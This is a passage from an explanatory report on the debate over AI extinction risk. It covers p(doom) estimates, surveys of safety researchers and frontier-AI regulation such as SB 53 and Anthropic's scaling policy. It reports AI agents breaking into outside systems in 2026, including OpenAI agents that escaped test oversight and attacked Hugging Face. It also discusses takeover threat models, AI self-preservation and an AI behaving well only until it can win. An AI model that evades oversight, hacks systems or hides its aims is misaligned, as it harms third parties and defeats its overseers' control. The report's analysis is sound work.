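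Only the first two rows measure nearly the same thing. Soares must have put the chance of extinction within twenty years at least as high as the chance within ten, so his estimate was at least 40 percentage points above the figure Hinton suggested to the newspaper. Hinton's other figure is more than five times as high as his first, but the quotations don't show how much of the gap comes from a change of mind and how much from a different question.

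Other people's estimates are even harder to compare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an older interview, Christiano gave a figure of about 10 per cent and agreed that he meant a loss of expected value, which is different from the probability that everyone dies. He thought his figure was lower than that of many people who care about the problem, but high enough to justify working on it. He reasoned that if good preparation could halve the risk, and one extra person could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, that person would reduce the risk by one in 20,000. The blogger Nostream, whom Mowshowitz discusses, puts existential risk at 10 to 20 per cent.

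Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that his estimate was 3.38 per cent about a year earlier. It is hard to trust an estimate to two decimal places when it has grown fivefold in a year. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has also warned of the danger. IBTimes UK mentions Hubinger and Hinton without giving either man's number, and advises readers to compare such estimates only in their original wording and with their original dates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former colleague of Hubinger's, claimed that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but that claim doesn't give a probability. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about it.

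### What the critics would accept instead

Most critics who reject the book's thesis are still alarmed. In *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier calls the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. But in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would have agreed with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone dies. She thinks the argument is flawed because the authors claim that current techniques must fail, not just that they could.

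Instead of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, Shlegeris would fully endorse the claim that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that every reason for hope has flaws, and that developers owe the public an extremely low probability of extinction but are not on track to achieve it. He calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic danger for ordinary readers. He tells them to skip the third part, which is about what to do, and would prefer smaller measures than it proposes. He also doubts that the authors make good public representatives, because they know little about experimental work on modern AI and can come across as "blowhards" to the people who do it.

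Piper thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have proved only about half of what they needed to, but still says that no company should be building superintelligence and that a democracy shouldn't let one try. Among the reviewers Mowshowitz collects, Steven Byrnes agrees with about 90 per cent of the book. John Pressman thinks alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but still expects the world to fail at it on its present course. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book very favourably, concedes that they are overconfident. The writer Aella mocked this kind of friendly criticism by imagining astronomers who respond to a warning about an asteroid by objecting that it is moving 20 per cent slower than claimed.

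Her joke works against critics who would do the same thing whatever the asteroid's speed, but not against Shlegeris or Christiano. The probability of disaster matters more for deciding what to do next than for deciding whether to worry. Work on monitoring or understanding AIs is mostly wasted if disaster is nearly certain on every path except a halt, but it could save a great many lives if the chance of disaster is one in five.

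### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies running the agents. People who accept the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone and people who reject it can both reconcile this with what they already believed.

People who accept the five premises see the break-ins as confirming the second and third. Developers had spent heavily on training these agents to behave, but the agents pursued something their developers did not intend and harmed uninvolved people. The break-ins also count against the hope that AI would remain a better ChatGPT that waits for questions.

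The critics see the same events as failures that people noticed and survived. Shlegeris had predicted that researchers would get used to seeing their AIs do harmful things nobody intended. Kraus had objected that nobody in the story of Sable thinks to suspect an AI, but in these events people did. Developers can now study real cases, which is what Christiano meant by learning before the attempt that matters.

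The critics' reading describes what happened better, since the damage was limited and the culprits were identifiable. But these agents could not have defeated humanity, so they belong to the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "before", and Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that people would survive failures in that period. Fewer incidents in the summer of 2027 would not settle the matter either. Shlegeris could take that as a sign that developers had learned something, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable AI to behave well for as long as it could not win.

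## How opinion is distributed among people who work on AI safety

Nobody knows how many people in the movement agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, or how many agree with critics such as Christiano and Shlegeris. The movement has no membership list, so researchers can't draw a random sample from it. Instead, they survey people they can reach, such as conference guests, forum readers or authors of papers. The opinions of these people may not represent those of the whole movement, so the results are good evidence only about the group sampled, and no such evidence exists for most of the movement.

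### The leaders at the 2026 summit

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people, or 15 per cent, gave a figure of 70 per cent or more, so pessimism close to Yudkowsky's is a minority opinion among these leaders but not a rare one.

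These figures aren't quite p(doom), because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different numbers. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future need not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

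The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone was yet using it to do them. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of this by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several people said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out manual work, since they expected robots to arrive last. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates.

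The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clear favourite was preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 respondents, or 73 per cent, wanted more resources for this, and the average score was +0.78. Takeover by a misaligned AI, the danger at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer.

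That −0.14 is easy to overinterpret. Across 59 people, it amounts to about eight points in total, the same result as if eight people had answered "less" and everyone else "the same". The question was also ambiguous. A critic of the survey guessed that some people had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and so had to choose what to cut. One respondent reported choosing whichever risks seemed most neglected. Someone who answered that way could vote to spend less on misaligned AI even if they feared it more than anything else.

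Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. In 2024, MIRI also put policy and communication ahead of research. The answers don't show whether these leaders want to advocate a pause or a halt, because the organisers didn't offer either as an option. One respondent complained about the omission and would have given a slowdown, pause or moratorium "much more".

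### Who was missing from the summit

The same critic objected that the guest list leaned heavily towards people around two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also disliked the procedure, saying that the organisers invited people who broadly agreed with one another, gave them memos in which some of the circle's central figures argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, polled them, and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed.

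One organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but thought this fair for a meeting about existential risk. The organiser doubted that the memos had made much difference, because attendees' votes soon determined how the memos were ranked and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The organiser's main impression was that the leaders held a wide range of views.

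Another commenter replied that this missed the point because several other groups also worry about existential risk, and listed five: the people around MIRI, PauseAI (which campaigns for a pause in AI development), academic machine learning, researchers on the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. Someone who had attended thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

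If fifteen more people from MIRI, PauseAI and similar groups had answered, and all of them had opposed spending more on AI-enabled human takeover, support would have fallen from 73 per cent (43 of 59) to 58 per cent (43 of 74). It would have taken 28 such responses to bring support below half.

A harsher test uses the critic's own guess that the guests represent only 30 per cent of the field. The 73 per cent of guests who agreed would then make up 22 per cent of the whole field, and about 40 per cent of everyone else would also have to agree to make a majority. That could easily be true, but the survey gives no evidence about it.

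The risk estimates are more sensitive to who is surveyed. Fifteen extra people with very high estimates would push the median above 25 per cent, though not above 50, because about three-quarters of the original answers were 50 or lower. The estimates are also biased, because people who think AI is fairly safe, or that AGI is a long way off, seldom become leaders in existential risk. Inviting more of MIRI's staff would make this bias worse. The median of 25 per cent is therefore much better evidence of what such leaders think than of how dangerous AI is.

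### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

MIRI was also absent from *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and approached some MIRI staff, but none of them were available. This was a serious gap because many interviewees criticised MIRI. Nine of the 17 thought the movement relied too much on theoretical arguments, chiefly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Hubinger defended MIRI's early research, arguing that nobody then had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on.

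The interviewer didn't raise every topic with every person, so each count is a minimum. Seven people accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two rejected it, but the other eight may not have discussed it. Seven emphasised regulation as a way to prevent disaster, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development and one opposed this. However, when the interviewer asked about the movement's mistakes, three people named campaigning for a pause, and only one defended a pause.

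Those numbers are too small to show which side was larger, but the interviews are better than a survey at showing people's reasons. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would have preferred AI to develop more slowly, but he opposed the pause proposals because he saw them as a panicked response to baseless theories about how AI would go wrong. He had noticed that language models usually do what people mean, even when a request is only a few words long, whereas the older theories had led people to expect a literal-minded genie. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had told it to.

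Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, worried more about extreme, possibly permanent inequality, which she considered about five times as likely as an AI takeover. At the summit, 73 per cent of respondents wanted more resources for a similar concern. Belrose also broadly favoured open-source AI, so people can share her fear of concentrated power without supporting MIRI's policy.

### Support for a pause or for regulation

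The polls that come closest to measuring support for MIRI's position are small and informal. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, offered readers of the Effective Altruism Forum a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Thirty-nine people voted:

| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
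| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory | 5% |

About fifteen people therefore wanted to stop or pause immediately. The median voter favored something between strong regulation and a pause that would begin only after a trigger, such as a major disaster. In a separate vote with 27 participants, at least two-thirds thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making the models more capable.

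*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* put much the same list to readers of LessWrong, also in August 2025, and about 30 people voted. The most popular option was to pause now if the whole world does so. Voters also strongly supported making AI progress very slow, and pausing if AI causes a disaster or greatly speeds up its own development. A pause by one country alone had almost no support, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

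One option was to shut AI down "for decades until something changes radically", for example through genetic enhancement of human intelligence. This is close to the halt that MIRI wants, and it got only moderate support on the website that Yudkowsky founded. The voters seem to have wanted a global pause, but many were reluctant to support one that would last for decades. There were only 30 self-selected voters, so this is weak evidence.

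The two polls also worked differently. On the Effective Altruism Forum, each person chose one place on a line. On LessWrong, people could support any number of options, and they seem to have backed anything they thought good, even if insufficient. Someone who wants a global pause but would settle for stricter liability laws would have had to choose in the forum poll, but could have voted for both on LessWrong. The polls can't show whether LessWrong's readers are keener on a pause than the forum's.

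Surveys of alignment researchers provide little evidence about support for a pause. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked about a full pause and a dramatic slowdown in a single question. Berg, replying for the survey team, conceded that the answers couldn't separate the two. The team had only wanted to know whether researchers considered the current pace acceptable. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that researchers generally expected AGI to be more than five years away, but that was an earlier survey and opinion may have changed since.

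AE Studio also surveyed effective altruists and found them lukewarm about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. A broader survey had given a different impression. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a member of the team attributed the difference mostly to sampling, because AE Studio had looked only for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Both results could be correct, since the broader survey covered a much wider group than these active workers.

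A newer project may eventually help show how opinion is distributed. In July 2026, *Community polls on alignment controversies II* invited forum readers to answer questions that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had already answered. The questions included whether safety benchmarks will become useless and whether models that misbehave in tests are merely playing a role. One reader declined to take part, saying the wording was too vague. The reader wrote that AGI might already exist or might never exist, depending on the definition, so an answer could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A team member accepted that the questions might need to be more specific, but said more detail could make them less accessible.

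### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain the disagreement as well as record it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

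Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. This split resembles the dispute between Piper and Yudkowsky over whether a very capable AI must have long-term goals.

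The safety researchers were firmly on the second side. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.3 on the claim that people can always turn AIs off, while academics averaged 2.9. Most of them wanted humanity to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", rather than never. Ten people from much the same programme can't represent safety researchers in general, but their preference for "eventually" is consistent with the opposition to "never" on LessWrong.

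Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Forty-seven per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 21 per cent for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and power. It was 8 per cent for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In his results, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, so 37 per cent knew at least a little.

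People who knew the safety literature worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, the movement could win over many experts by explaining itself better.

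Field's own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the same pattern would appear even if the reading changed no one's mind. Field also had each respondent read a short passage, such as a summary of the alignment problem by Russell or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the news article. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but only this part of the study could show whether exposure causes concern. It is also normal for specialists not to know some of their field's jargon. Forty-one per cent of the same experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

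### What AI researchers at large worry about

Most AI researchers don't belong to the movement, and a much larger survey suggests that few of them worry most about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024, which was emailed to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. Of the 4,260 people in the final data, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. On a separate question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

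Only about 5.3 per cent of those invited finished the survey. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started it. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. The answers are also more than two years old and predate the break-ins of summer 2026.

The 3.4 per cent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that sorting thousands of them by hand involved subjective judgment. She admits that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because the team put a larger group, the 4 per cent of answers that raised worries about controlling or aligning AI, in a separate category. Other categories included advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent).

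Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12 per cent. That is an upper limit, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Many of the answers about control probably expressed a concern like Yudkowsky's, so researchers whose main worry resembled his were a small minority, somewhere between 3 and 12 per cent.

Researchers who were asked directly about catastrophe gave a very different impression. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers how likely human-level AI was to lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

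| Survey | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | The chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | median estimate of 5% |
| Field | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

The percentages are compatible because the 3.4 per cent is a share of people and the 5 per cent is a probability. If 100 researchers each thought there was a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a near certainty that criminals would misuse AI, they might all name misuse as their biggest worry, and none would name existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction would still be 5 per cent. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most insure against it.

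An open question shows what is on people's minds and what they put first, but not how many of them consider extinction a serious possibility. O'Donovan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute the AI Impacts figure, and Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", claims too much.

Direct questions have the opposite weakness, because people who may never have thought about extinction have to give a number for it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Agreeing with a statement is even easier than giving a number. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120 per cent, at least a fifth of the respondents must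 have agreed with both statements.

Who runs a survey may also affect the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk, but they want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier study by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, suspected that knowing the survey came from Bensinger had influenced some people's answers. The order of questions could also influence answers. A survey that uses both kinds of question would do better to put the open one first, because people who have just estimated the odds of human extinction are more likely to mention it when asked what worries them.

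## Regulation that lets frontier development continue

Regulation without a pause was the most popular choice in the Effective Altruism Forum's poll. That label covers everything from a promise on a company's website to a licence that a government can revoke. The rules fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | The company | A threshold the company sets for itself | Bad publicity |
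| Transparency and incident reporting | The company, which must inform the state or the public | A new model or a dangerous event | A fine |
| Independent audits | The company and an outside auditor | Usually the calendar | A fine |
| Mandatory standards with licensing or liability | The company, while a regulator or court judges whether it did enough | Building a covered model, or causing harm | Loss of the licence, a court order or damages |

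### What companies promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and listed the safeguards that each level needed. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other developers published similar policies that also set conditions for halting, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

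Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adopted that July, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

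Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, until it does at least as well as they do. Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a high bar. If developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from better algorithms, progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

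Neither promise covers the most dangerous situation, a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that doesn't oblige it to do anything. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, objected that making an unconditional policy conditional was a massive change, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original if it had meant it. Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it already had rivals when it adopted the original policy in 2023.

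Anthropic is mostly responsible for noticing when it breaks its own policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, which was probably sensible because the shorter deadline encouraged rushed testing, but most regulated companies can't change a deadline they have missed. Anthropic now also plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, but it must do so only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if a trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

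On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems. All of these commitments are voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

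Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step. It commits companies with very different attitudes to safety to some outside evaluation. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

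### Transparency and incident reports

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047's successor, SB 53, as the milder version. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

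California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish risk assessments with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

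A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company under the strictest duties, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company might well consider the fine worth paying if breaking the rules lets it release a profitable model a month earlier. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the maximum was originally $10 million, and late amendments also restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

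SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, since the state can fine the company for breaking its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so the easiest way to avoid a fine is to promise little. Anthropic also keeps the documents it writes for regulators separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy does not automatically violate SB 53.

Anthropic supported the law, and its co-founder Jack Clark said that it provides "real accountability". OpenAI and Meta were also fairly positive, according to *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025). In 2026, after its agents broke into another company, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*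 presents this as a reversal because OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024. That must refer to SB 1047, because SB 53 was not introduced until January 2025.

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template, with local additions.

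### Audits

Illinois made the most important addition when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as California's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The earlier laws required a company to write down how it manages risk, and the law firm Cooley (2026) says it must now show that those processes work.

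The Secure AI Project and Anthropic both asked for changes to the bill. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that it gives private citizens no right to sue. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, three times California's.

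California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence if they were sued over harm. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have protected them when the certifier had missed something. A second California bill, AB 1405, would instead have regulated the auditors, by requiring them to register with the state.

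An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason not to find too much. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since its policy rules out reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether auditors are still independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, welcomes this as a lesson learned from finance. But even an independent auditor can do little about a weak framework if its only job is to check that the company follows it.

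### Licences and liability

Under all three state laws, the company still decides whether to train or release a model. A licensing law would give that decision to a regulator. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

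Liability applies after harm has occurred. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has drafted a strict liability law under which a frontier developer would pay for a catastrophe whether or not it had been careless. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Only those who train or control models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be liable, not startups or users.

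In a separate product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control. A compute threshold is much easier to check than this capability test, but a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The capability test would cover that model, though lawyers could argue for years about whether it applied.

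The advantage of strict liability is that nobody in government has to know which safeguards work. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to find out for itself. But no company can pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore better suited to a disaster that kills hundreds of people than to the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

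### Federal law against state law

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of the administration's moves is a statute.

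The FRONTIER Act would be one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. When their draft appeared in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The bill as introduced covers developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

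In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, overriding only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan had not released the full text.

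Industry wants a single set of national AI rules. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

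Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the country's governors also assign it risks of national and international scope. SB 53 deals with these risks, so its defenders can't count on support from everyone who opposes pre-emption.

### The case for starting with weak rules

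Incrementalists argue that weak rules are worth having because they expose problems and build the capacity to regulate, and because legislators can tighten them later.

The first premise is the best supported. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union all drew on the companies' voluntary policies when they wrote their laws. California's emergency office must now receive and review incident reports, and Illinois will charge large developers fees to pay for running its law. A government that later wanted to issue licences would already have a list of the companies and some officials who had dealt with them.

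For the second premise, incrementalists can point to other dangerous industries. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a paper that proposes mandatory incident reporting, compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. But the biggest test so far went badly. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer can't report something it hasn't noticed, which is a good argument for OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory.

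Legislators have tightened some rules and loosened others. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed its law, and Trahan's outline is stricter than her original bill. But SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that mostly requires notices. Tightening also takes time. In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree among themselves on the pace of development, because progress was likely to outrun governments. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their statement that they did not see this as a replacement for legislation, but their doubt that governments can keep up should still worry incrementalists.

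Critics object that weak rules can be worse than none, because they reassure people without protecting them and let companies judge their own compliance. California's complaint describes such a case, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of the company, and no court has decided who is right.

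Incrementalists reply that prosecutors can use a company's public promises against it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. This answers the objection that companies will break their promises, but not the objection that the promises are too weak, since companies can keep weak promises without making anyone much safer. Audits don't fix this unless legislators also set minimum standards for the frameworks. MIRI would add that a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still build a superintelligence.

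### People who distrust the regulators

Some opponents of regulation think it protects big companies from competition. Jacobs reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found thoughtful provisions in SB 53 but warned that its approach could further concentrate market power in the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, worried that the bill would discourage startups. Both have an interest in lighter rules, but the economic argument is generally sound. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01 per cent at one that earns $50 billion.

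This argument would be much stronger against a licensing system that made newcomers wait for approval before training their first large model than it is against SB 53, which exempts startups with less than $500 million in revenue from its most expensive duties.

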